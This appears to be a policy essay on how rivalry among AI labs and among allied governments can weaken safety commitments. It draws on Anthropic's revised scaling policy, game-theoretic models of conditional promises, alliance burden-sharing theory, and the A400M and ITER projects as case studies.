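On 24 February, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, which meant it would stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold if it could not be sure of making the model safe. The new version dropped that promise. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to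 Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The policy makes a collective action argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. The model of Armstrong and colleagues offers some support, since in it a leader that slows down can lose to a more reckless team. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before competition had tested it.

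In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) blames ambiguous evidence and an anti-regulatory political climate as well as competition. Its models had become good enough at biology to pass most quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Yet slower and better studies did not show clearly that the risk was high, and more powerful models came out before those studies finished. Some safeguards in the old policy might also have been impossible for any company to achieve alone, even one without competitors. The post cites the think tank RAND, which says that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

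According to Atlas Daily, the physicist Max Tegmark, a longtime campaigner on AI risk, told Axios that the companies had spent years stalling regulation. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That is a fair criticism of the industry as a whole, though it fits Anthropic less well because the company publicly supported some safety laws. It still explains why a lab should not treat competition as inevitable.

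Anthropic changed its promise openly rather than breaking it, so it was not cutting a corner by the standard of its own commitments. It has also, in effect, published its own estimate of what all labs would jointly choose. A table in the policy lists the company's plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter for the most advanced models. For instance, the recommendations call for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not exploit or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans ambitious security research towards that goal but does not guarantee that it will succeed.

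Anthropic credits the old promise with pushing it to build better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, because it could not otherwise launch its models. The replacement relies more on public disclosure, and its rules make a bad decision more visible without forbidding it. Anthropic now sets public safety goals, grades its own progress, and publishes risk reports every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other labs' models are dangerous anyway, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the report.

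### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what the company must do:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
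| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

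A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. It can do this by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, to roughly double its earlier pace, that probably comes from AI doing the research.

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic may still pause in that case (this has been explicit in the policy since April), but it does not promise to. In the race models, the temptation to cut corners is also strongest in this case.

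OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, is vaguer. It recommends safeguards for the whole industry and warns that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

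The difference between the OpenAI and Anthropic clauses matters most when a lab does not know what its competitors are doing. OpenAI must keep its higher standard because it has not confirmed that anyone else has fallen below it, while Anthropic may keep to its less demanding plan because it lacks the strong evidence that would oblige it to do more. A coalition that wanted promises to hold under uncertainty would do better to copy OpenAI's default of keeping the higher standard.

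All three policies let a careless developer loosen the obligations of careful ones, even if the careless developer is outside the coalition. Anthropic's duty to match its competitors applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a Chinese lab were about to build a highly capable model with weak protections, Anthropic would have no duty under this clause to match OpenAI, even if OpenAI were very careful.

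### Two labs that promise to match each other

Conditional promises can work well or badly with exactly the same wording. Suppose two labs compete month by month, and each can be careful or careless. The table gives their monthly payoffs, in the same proportions as the earlier example from Han and colleagues:

| | Lab B careful | Lab B careless |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A careful** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
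| **Lab A careless** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Without any promises, this is another prisoner's dilemma. If each lab promises to match the other's level of care, the promises don't determine what that level will be. The labs keep their promises if both are careful, but also if both are careless, even though each then gets 3 a month instead of 5.

What happens next depends on how quickly each lab can see what the other is doing. Suppose there is a 10% chance after every month that the contest ends, so it lasts ten months on average. One lab changes its level and sticks to the new one, and the other matches it after a delay. The next table shows the average total payoff of the lab that moves first:

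| Delay before the other lab matches | Cutting corners when both were careful | Becoming careful when both were careless |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 35.7, instead of 50 | 40.5, instead of 30 |
| 7 months | 45.7, instead of 50 | 23.9, instead of 30 |
| 12 months | 51.5, instead of 50 | 14.1, instead of 30 |

If a competitor matches a lab's change within four months, a careful lab does not gain by cutting corners, and a careless lab gains by improving first because its competitor soon follows. If the delay is five to ten months, neither lab gains by changing first, so two labs that are both careful or both careless stay that way. If it is eleven months or more, a lab gains by cutting corners even if its competitor keeps its promise to match.

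The numbers are invented, but the pattern applies more widely. It also depends on nobody knowing when the contest will end. If both labs knew that a government would award the contract on 1 June, each could cut corners in the last weeks, too late for the other to respond. Matching promises are therefore weakest shortly before a big award, or shortly before a lab expects a decisive lead.

Real labs probably notice some of their rivals' changes much faster than others. A lab that becomes more careful will usually announce it, while one that drops a test will probably keep quiet. The delay in the table could therefore be two months for a visible improvement and twelve for a hidden lapse. The same lab could then gain both by raising standards that its competitors can see and by cutting those they can't.

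If one lab misreads another's behavior, both can also end up careless about safety, even if neither set out to cheat. After the 2025 reports that OpenAI had shortened its testing, for instance, a competitor could not easily have told whether OpenAI was skipping work or had automated it. If that competitor had assumed the worst and shortened its own tests, OpenAI could have cited that as a reason to do less itself.

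### How rivalry hides the evidence

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in November 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on internal data the company shared. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

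There is a good safety argument for such redactions. If the evidence reveals how to speed up AI research, publishing it would intensify the race. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead. The policy allows redactions for both public safety and trade secrets, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

The missing evidence bears on the threshold that activates Anthropic's conditional promises. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones. Anthropic may therefore be close to meeting the conditions in the first row of its table, if it also has clear evidence that it leads every competitor. It seems unlikely to have such evidence, since Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely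 more than a few months apart.

The duty to match careful competitors has a similar weakness. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of how well they control their risks, and Anthropic may never get that evidence if they redact their reports as heavily as it did. Each lab would have a defensible reason for its secrecy, but their combined secrecy would keep the promises meant to make them careful from taking effect.

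Letting a trusted outsider see the full evidence solves part of the problem. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration, so the report would have misled a competitor that relied on it. For a highly capable model, Anthropic requires at least one outside review whenever redactions would stop a reader from judging the company's conclusions. The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and publish their opinion of it. A competitor that trusted the reviewers could use their opinion without learning the secrets behind it.

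### Competing to be the careful lab

Competition can encourage safety as well as threaten it, because labs also compete for a reputation for being careful. Amodei says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

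There is some evidence for this "race to the top". Anthropic says that within a few months of its first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and that some companies later added comparable filters against biological weapons. The surge in downloads after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms suggests that some consumers reward a public stand. Even OpenAI, which signed its own Pentagon deal the day after that refusal, advertised the deal as having more safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified AI work.

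But these examples mostly concern things that outsiders can see and that labs can afford. Publishing a safety policy costs much less than pausing for months, and a new app user cannot tell whether the company ran all its tests. When Anthropic's policy reached the point where it might have required a costly pause, the company concluded that it could not rely on others to follow. The race to the top seems to work less well for safety practices that are expensive and hidden, which are the ones labs are most tempted to skimp on.

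The strategy may also speed up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei acknowledges that a lab raises other labs' standards more when it leads, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low to justify this, and notes that Amodei himself believes a lab can set an example from second place. This is a strong objection to using the race to the top as a reason for going faster, but a weaker one to copying good practices, which a coalition could encourage whichever lab was ahead.

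Many employees apparently want a slower race. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Their request fits the prisoner's dilemma well, because people caught in one want a rule that binds everyone. It also supports the idea that labs' staff feel less enmity toward rival labs than their shareholders do. But the signatories do not decide when their companies release models, and they may want joint restraint without being willing to fall behind alone.

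Anthropic's own decisions in November 2026 are better evidence, because they involve a real sacrifice. The company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to better protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and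 security work and was moving more than 100 others.

If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it. Anthropic's conditional clauses did not clearly require the delay, so a lab can evidently slow down without a binding promise, even in a close race. The delay also roughly fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can give up some of its lead for safety and stay ahead. It is much weaker evidence of what a lab that was behind would do, and that lab may be the most tempted to cut corners.

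Some observers doubted that the delay was a real sacrifice. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and was moving its chips to later stages of training. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. A third expected the company to keep its word unless it was within months of superintelligence, since cheating earlier would damage its reputation for little gain. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what Anthropic had planned before the pause and how it used its chips during those weeks.

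Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the opening on the day of the announcement, according to Nolan. This is some evidence against the assumption that investors always demand speed. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, especially as rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Anthropic also said that it would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the next one. Amodei, its chief executive, suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in that way, as part of the legislation he proposes for all frontier labs. The two rules are not identical, and the shorter one is an experiment that Anthropic may extend. But the gap gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens safety precautions, even at a lab that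 wants to slow down, since Amodei would accept a wait at least four times as long if his competitors had to wait too.

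## Member governments, national champions and shares of the project

A government could make every lab wait equally long, as Amodei wants. But the governments in a coalition also compete with one another, and a safety rule that benefits the coalition as a whole may make one member lose a site or a company.

Governments have several ways to weaken safety inside a project they support. A minister could insist that a domestic firm supply something a foreign firm makes better, or tell national inspectors to go easy on a local data centre. A government could also resist a test that might embarrass its national champion, a company whose success it treats as the country's own. Even ministers who care about safety can do these things, because the jobs go to their own voters and most of the added risk falls on their allies.

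### Paying for safety that everyone enjoys

In the 1960s, American politicians complained that NATO's smaller members spent too little on defence. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, the economists Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argued that national self-interest would produce this result. An army that deters an attack on one ally also protects the others, so shared defence is a public good. Each ally buys defence only until the next unit costs more than it is worth to that ally, ignoring its value to the others.

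They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis, which would buy six units of defence on its own, and Little Atlantis, which would buy two. Once the two are allies, Big Atlantis still buys six units. That gives Little Atlantis three times as much defence as it would have bought, so it buys none. In a more realistic version, Little Atlantis spends some of its savings on defence, but less than its proportional share.

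The same reasoning applies to a coalition's spending on AI safety. Suppose another team of independent testers costs $10 million a year, and its work is worth $8 million a year to the United States and $0.5 million to each of eight smaller members. The team is worth $12 million to the coalition as a whole, but no member would pay for it alone.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 14 NATO members in 1964 and found a moderate link between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence (a rank correlation of 0.49). Portugal was an exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7% of its income on defence, a larger share than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army also served a purely national purpose.

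Governments contribute more when they gain such private benefits. Olson and Zeckhauser suggest that allies who distrust each other may field larger forces, because each also wants protection from the others. By the same logic, a government would fund its own AI testing institute more readily than a common one, since a national institute also gives it expertise and influence. A domestic lab offers still larger private benefits, including tax revenue and a stronger negotiating position, but mainly by being fast and successful. A member could therefore spend too little on shared testing and a great deal on its national champion.

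Large members may also have to do most of the slowing down. Zeckhauser later noted that when the oil cartel OPEC cut production to keep prices high, Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to make disproportionately deep cuts. A pause in AI development is similar, because every member benefits from the lower risk but the country with the most labs gives up the most.

Punishing a small member is also hard. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that allies cannot easily threaten to expel one another, because losing a member to the enemy would hurt them all. An AI coalition would have particular trouble threatening the Netherlands, whose lithography machines it would need to make advanced chips.

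The theory allows one exception to unequal burdens. In an all-out war, or when countries feel exceptionally insecure, they may keep up their own efforts regardless of how much their allies do. Britain did so from 1941 to 1944 while the United States mobilised. Fear of an adversary could therefore lead small members to do their full share of the coalition's safety work, although the total would still fall short of what the members would choose if they decided together.

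### What a shortcut costs each member

Small members may also be tempted to cut corners, because a member with only a small share of the project's gains bears only a small share of the loss when something goes wrong.

In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States would hold 52% of the project, and the eight smaller founders would hold about 1.9% each if they split their 15% equally. Suppose the project is worth $1 trillion and that skipping a security review adds a 5% chance that thieves steal its models and make the project worthless. Skipping the review would cost the project $50 billion in expected value. The United States would bear $26 billion of that loss and each small founder about $0.94 billion.

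If the shortcut lets a company in the small country finish early and win work worth $2 billion to that country, its government has a net gain of more than $1 billion, while the coalition as a whole loses $48 billion. The United States would need a private gain of more than $26 billion for the same shortcut to be worthwhile.

The United States would not necessarily be the most careful member, because most of the coalition's frontier labs are American and the country's private gains from haste could also be much larger. A small founder could do this much damage only if it controlled something important, which it might, since half of the project's computing power would be on the smaller founders' territory.

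The calculation covers only financial losses. A country's losses from a physical catastrophe don't depend on its stake in the project. If the same shortcut also adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the small country $2 trillion, the country's total expected loss rises by $2 billion to $2.94 billion, and a $2 billion contract no longer justifies the shortcut.

Even then, the government counts only the harm to its own country, so it would accept more risk than the members would choose together. It might also think the catastrophe too unlikely to count, and then only the $0.94 billion would matter to it. The equity example is therefore most useful for thinking about stolen models, failed training runs and other mainly commercial losses.

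### Fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment

A government might want a domestic lab for reasons other than money. In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, Snyder (1984) described two fears that allies have to balance, crediting the ideas to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment means that an ally fails to keep its obligations. Entrapment means that an ally drags a country into a conflict over interests it does not share. Guarding against one fear tends to make the other worse, because firm support makes an ally less likely to leave but can also make it more stubborn and aggressive.

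In a coalition built around American labs, members might fear that Washington would cut them off from the best models once AGI exists. A domestic lab would give a member some protection, but only if it stayed close to the frontier, so the member's government would have a reason to rush it. A member without a lab might try to stay in Washington's favour by keeping quiet when an American company skipped a safety test.

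Snyder's history suggests that the more dependent ally makes the concessions. Before the First World War, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, and strengthened that alliance by promising more. France had the stronger position with Britain and got a firmer commitment from it. Nearly every American ally is the more dependent partner on frontier AI, although the countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have some power of their own.

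Snyder thought the dilemma was milder when two superpowers dominate, because each needs to keep its allies. The rivalry between the United States and China resembles that situation, which should reassure allies as long as Washington needs their chips, talent and markets. If AGI could replace much of what allies contribute, their fear of abandonment would be much more reasonable.

Fear of entrapment should make allies more careful. A government that worries about American labs racing recklessly has reason to fund its own testers and demand a say over when the project deploys a model. Snyder notes that a country can restrain an ally by threatening to withhold support. A member that makes lithography machines, for instance, could refuse to deliver them until the project finished its tests.

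Entrapment in war seems to be rare, at least for the United States. According to RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?*, scholars have not found a war that the country fought because its commitment had emboldened an ally. Concern for allies and for its reputation contributed to its wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya. But this record understates the danger from AI, because a country can usually stay out of an ally's war but not out of a pandemic that an ally's badly tested model helped someone to start.

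### An "Airbus for AGI"

Democracies left out of an American project could use threats to get in. MacAskill suggests they might start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker. Once they had strong AI of their own, they could threaten to cut corners and race faster, or to sell their model weights to China. They could also buy as many chips as possible and refuse to use them outside an international project.

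He concedes that such demands are very unlikely today. But he expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that missing out could mean total disempowerment. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under his plan.

Washington could reasonably doubt that member countries would carry out a threat to cut corners on safety, because they would suffer from an accident too. To convince the Americans, they would need a lab near the frontier and a visible willingness to run it carelessly, which would already create the danger they were threatening. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, the leader cuts its own safety precautions when the runner-up is close and hostile, even if the runner-up never wins.

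European governments considered a milder version of this threat in the 1960s. According to Forethought, they thought about threatening to build a rival to the American-led satellite system, realised their technology was not good enough, and negotiated instead. They still won a rule requiring 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share for fourteen kinds of important decision. The United States had its own reasons for wanting partners, which probably mattered more than any threat.

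For member countries, threatening to withhold chips or lithography machines would be better than threatening to race carelessly. Some of them already control these supplies, and carrying out the threat would slow the American project rather than add another reckless competitor. Selling model weights to China would be the worst option, since it would speed up the coalition's adversary and give Washington a strong reason never to share secrets with these allies.

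Even if an Airbus for AGI brought its founders into a joint project, they would still have an expensive lab and would probably expect the project to give it work.

### The A400M: an engine for every country

Airbus went through this kind of bargaining over the A400M, a military transport plane developed for seven countries. Under the 2003 contract, Germany ordered 60, France 50, Spain 27 and Britain 25, while Turkey, Belgium and Luxembourg ordered 18 between them. The programme was to cost about €20 billion.

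The buyers had agreed in 1997 that the manufacturer would choose its suppliers on quality and price. Countries would get work roughly in line with their orders, but only if this did not harm the programme. By 2009 the project was years behind. A French Senate report that year found that the contract did not formally guarantee each country work in proportion to its orders, but that its "work allocation" clause came very close to doing so.

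The engine caused the most trouble. Andrew Doyle, writing for FlightGlobal, reported that Airbus shelved an early choice between two European designs under political pressure, because picking either would have left engine companies in some of the buying countries without work. Airbus then raised its power requirement, and Europe's main engine companies jointly offered a new design, according to the trade publication AIN (2009).

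Their competitor, Pratt & Whitney Canada, was at first 20% cheaper. FlightGlobal reported that Airbus's chief executive called it the winner "without doubt", at least until the Europeans made a much lower offer. Some German legislators said they would not fund the plane if the Canadian company won. Airbus's parent company, EADS, gave the European consortium time to improve its bid and then chose it as the best overall solution, according to DW's *With Engine Contract, Europeans Takes Care of Own*. France's defence minister later told the Assemblée nationale that Airbus had been responsible for the choice. The senators, who had heard from both sides, concluded that the choice reflected the governments' wishes.

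The consortium consisted of Rolls-Royce, the French company Snecma, Germany's MTU and Spain's ITP, and at first none of them was in charge. Snecma built the main computer that controlled each engine, while MTU wrote its software and supplied a second computer to monitor it. The whole control system had 275,000 instructions, about three times as many as the one on Airbus's A380 airliner. The consortium needed records of how its programmers had written the software to get civil certification, but was slow to produce them. The senators expected this to delay the first flight by about two years.

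They thought that a purely industrial decision would probably not have given the engine to four companies without a leader, and that the delay might then have been avoidable. But they warned against blaming the preference for a European engine. They attributed the trouble to weak supervision by EADS, the consortium's lack of leadership and the failure of one of its members. Problems with the navigation systems would probably have made the plane late anyway.

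One dispute comes closer to corner-cutting. Airbus's military subsidiary told the senators that the seven governments had refused to pay for a programme to identify and reduce technical risks, which was then estimated to cost $500 million, because they thought the main contract should cover it. If this account is right, the governments declined to pay extra to find out whether the work was feasible, although they cared a great deal about who got it. But the company had an obvious interest in blaming its customers, and the senators also criticised the company for thinking the studies unnecessary.

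On 9 May 2015, an A400M crashed near Seville during a test flight, killing four of the six people on board. While installing software, Airbus workers had accidentally erased data that three of the plane's four engines needed. That month, Airbus said the plane had no structural fault but there was a serious quality problem in final assembly, according to DW's *Did computer bug cause A400M crash?* (2015).

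Spanish military investigators completed a confidential report two years after the A400M crash. *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes its findings, based on extracts and people familiar with the inquiry. Seven months before the crash, the engine consortium had warned Airbus and Europe's aviation safety agency that installation errors could erase engine data, and that technicians might get no alert before take-off. The investigators found that the response was inadequate and that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis. They also found that Airbus and the consortium disagreed about who should have installed the software, with the consortium claiming authority under civil rules and Airbus under military ones.

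Hepher reported no finding that the division of work between countries was to blame. It is reasonable to suspect that the division made it harder to settle who had to act on a warning, since political bargaining had helped to create the consortium. But commercial partners can also quarrel over responsibility, and neither Hepher nor the senators reported that anyone had skipped a check to win work for their own country. The A400M is good evidence that governments will override a manufacturer's first choice to get work for their own companies, but much weaker evidence that this made the plane less safe.

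### ITER: parts from seven members and a regulator that could say no

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, deliberately divides work by nationality. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, so it is not an alliance against a common adversary. About 90% of members' contributions are finished components and buildings rather than cash, according to ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie*. The organization's *The world's largest Erector set* describes this as a way for members to strengthen their fusion industries at home, though one that adds complexity.

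The ITER reactor's vacuum vessel, a steel chamber that is also its first safety barrier, is made of nine sectors. South Korea agreed to make two and Europe the other seven, but South Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors*.

The first sectors of ITER's vessel arrived with edges too uneven for the automatic welding machines that would join them. Cooling pipes on the vessel's heat shield were also cracking because traces of chloride had corroded the steel. *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, by Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, describes how engineers took apart the first assembled module to repair both faults, although they expected a delay of about three years.

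In a presentation of the same work, Noh (2025) traced the uneven edges to the order of manufacture. The manufacturers had cut the edges to shape before welding each sector's segments together, and had not allowed for the steel shrinking during welding. The Korean and European manufacturers used the same welding techniques, so all nine sectors had the problem to some degree, according to ITER Organization's *Vacuum vessel repair*. This counts against the simplest explanation based on work shares, in which one country's favoured company delivers bad parts. Noh and colleagues also do not blame the division of work for the cracked pipes.

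France's nuclear safety regulator, ASN, had already stopped the project from assembling the reactor inside its outer casing, a step that needed its approval. ASN's president gave seven reasons in a letter dated 25 January, *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022). Most concerned radiation and the building. For example, the shielding design was unfinished, and the foundation slab had come away from some of its earthquake supports. The last reason was the misshapen sectors, and he also urged ITER to avoid any work on them that would be hard to reverse.

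ITER Organization's own account, *Tokamak assembly hold point*, was milder, calling the faults "limited dimensional nonconformities" and the regulator's questions a normal part of the process. In May 2022, ITER lifted the first module into the reactor pit, planning to repair the edges there. That same month, a preliminary analysis blamed corrosion for leaks in the heat shield, and ITER later had to remove the module. The timing could reflect pressure to keep to the schedule, but Noh and colleagues do not discuss that.

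The project has since recovered. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the project had installed six of the nine modules, almost six months ahead of schedule. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects*' main lesson from the turnaround is to pay as much attention to how parts fit together as to technical excellence.

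The most useful lesson for an AI coalition is that ITER's regulator did not depend on the bargain among the members. France hosts ITER and gains jobs from it, but a French agency that supplied no parts could still halt assembly. If a halt had required a vote, the members making the parts would have had to vote to delay their own project.

### Easing AI rules to stay competitive

Allied governments already weigh safety against competitiveness in their own AI rules. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden administration order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. His replacement order made American dominance in AI the official goal. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the United States was in a race with adversaries and that its companies could not win under cumbersome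 regulation.

In July 2025 the heads of Airbus, the Dutch lithography company ASML, the French AI lab Mistral and dozens of other European companies asked the European Union to pause its AI Act for two years. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months from August 2026. It said the necessary technical standards were not ready, and presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut costs and make Europe more competitive. But it had let the duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for frontier labs, take effect on time in August 2025.

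Britain's government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, then delayed its bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make the country less attractive to AI companies. Snyder's theory predicts this behaviour from an ally that fears losing American favour more than it fears American recklessness. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, but the government promised not to fine companies for at least a year, to give them time to adapt.

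These governments acted openly, and none of them broke a safety promise to an ally. Some of the delays may be sensible, since a rule protects nobody if companies do not know how to follow it. The examples all show governments easing rules, while other laws, such as California's SB 53, added duties in the same period. Even so, these examples are good evidence of the pressure on ministers, who publicly cited competitiveness or the burden on companies as reasons for asking less of AI developers. Trump justified his policy by pointing to adversaries. The British and European governments seem to have worried at least as much about losing companies and investment to the United States, their ally.

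## How a shared adversary could restrain corner-cutting

A common enemy might make allies treat one another better, even though ministers often cite an adversary when they ease safety rules. For an AI coalition, the argument is that every member loses if the adversary reaches advanced AI first, and that rivalry between members uses up chips, researchers and political attention that the coalition needs to win. Members can see this, the argument goes, so the more they fear the adversary, the less they will compete with one another and the better they will keep their promises, including those about safety.

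The first three steps are plausible but only partly true. An American lab might lose foreign customers to a Chinese one and still keep its contracts at home. Some rivalry is useful because it pushes labs to improve. And every lab may see the waste but wait for the others to stop first. Even so, there is a good case that a greater threat reduces rivalry. The step from less rivalry to more safety is the weakest.

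### Simmel, Coser and the group cohesion effect

According to *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2005), chroniclers in eleventh-century Milan remarked that their fellow citizens turned on each other when they had no outside enemies. The German sociologist Georg Simmel developed this idea into a general account in 1908, arguing that a fight with outsiders pulls a group's members so close together that they must either get along or break up.

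*The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), by the American sociologist Lewis Coser, added a condition to Simmel's work. An outside conflict unites a group only if its members already think the group is worth preserving and see the threat as aimed at all of them. Otherwise it may divide them. A coalition might not meet this condition if, say, European members came to see the race as a contest between Washington and Beijing that they would lose either way.

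Researchers now call this pattern, in which fiercer conflict between groups reduces conflict within them, the group cohesion effect. A survey of research up to the mid-1970s, which Münster and Staal cite, found that the effect occurs, but only under some conditions.

### Münster's model of two contests at once

Groups that face a shared adversary tend to fight less among themselves, which sociologists usually explain by loyalty. The economist Johannes Münster (2004) showed in *Simultaneous inter- and intra-group conflicts* that selfish people would do the same if their time were limited.

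In his model, several groups of equal size share one economy. Each person divides one unit of time among productive work, a contest against other groups, and a contest within their own group. Everyone's productive work adds to a common output. The contest between groups determines each group's share of that output, and the contest within each group determines how that share is split among its members.

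Both contests reward relative effort, and they reward it more strongly when their "decisiveness" is higher. A group that puts twice as much effort into the outer contest as its only rival gets 59% of the output if the decisiveness is 0.5, 67% if it is 1, and 89% if it is 3. The model also allows some of the output to be shared equally regardless of effort, which lowers the stakes.

When the outer contest becomes more decisive, an hour spent on it earns more, while an hour spent fighting allies or working productively does not, so people move time into the outer contest. They do this even if they don't care about their group, because each member's income is a share of what the group gets, and a large share is worth little if the group gets almost nothing.

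Consider two blocs with two labs each. The contests decide the whole output, the inner contest has a decisiveness of 0.5, and output is proportional to productive work. Münster's formulas then give this division of each lab's time:

| Decisiveness of the outer contest | Rivalry with the allied lab | Contest with the other bloc | Productive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
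| 3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Rivalry between allies falls by half from the top row to the bottom, as the argument predicts. But productive work also falls by half, and so does each lab's income, because the two blocs' extra efforts cancel out. In Münster's formulas, the contest between blocs always cuts the time spent on rivalry between allies and on productive work by the same proportion.

The effect also works in reverse, with groups that have less internal conflict fighting harder against outsiders. Suppose the allies in the bottom row and the other bloc both find a better way to settle their internal disputes, which halves the decisiveness of each bloc's inner contest. The allies then spend 11% of their time on rivalry with each other, down from 20%. About three-quarters of the time they save goes into the contest with the other bloc, and a quarter goes into productive work.

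The cohesion effect depends on effort being scarce. Münster also studied a version in which people compete for a fixed prize and can buy as much effort as they like, and there the effect disappears. If the four labs compete for a prize worth 100, raising the decisiveness of the outer contest from 0.5 to 1 doubles each lab's spending on that contest from about 3 to 6.25, but its spending on rivalry with its ally stays at 6.25.

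An AI coalition cannot quickly increase its supply of advanced chips or experienced researchers, so in a sudden crisis its labs would have to divert them from other uses, perhaps from competing with each other. Money is less limited. Over several years, fear of China could help labs raise more from investors and governments, and they could then afford to compete harder against both China and each other. The cohesion effect should therefore be stronger in a short emergency than in a long race with growing budgets.

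### Outside conflict as a way to keep the peace

The players in Münster's model cannot choose the outer contest. Governments have more choice, and Münster and Staal (2011) found that they may choose conflict abroad to prevent conflict at home. In their model, each group first decides collectively how much every member must put into the outer conflict. Members then decide individually how to divide their remaining resources between productive work and fighting each other. In equilibrium, groups always choose enough outer conflict to stop the internal fighting.

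They do so because members who are free to fight each other will put some of their resources into production and waste the rest fighting. The group can send those wasted resources against outsiders without producing any less, and it may win a larger share of the output. Suppose there are two groups of two people, with output again proportional to work. In one version, members left to themselves would spend half of their resources fighting each other. The groups therefore put half of everyone's resources into the outer conflict and leave the other half for production, so keeping peace inside the group takes exactly as many resources as the internal fighting would have.

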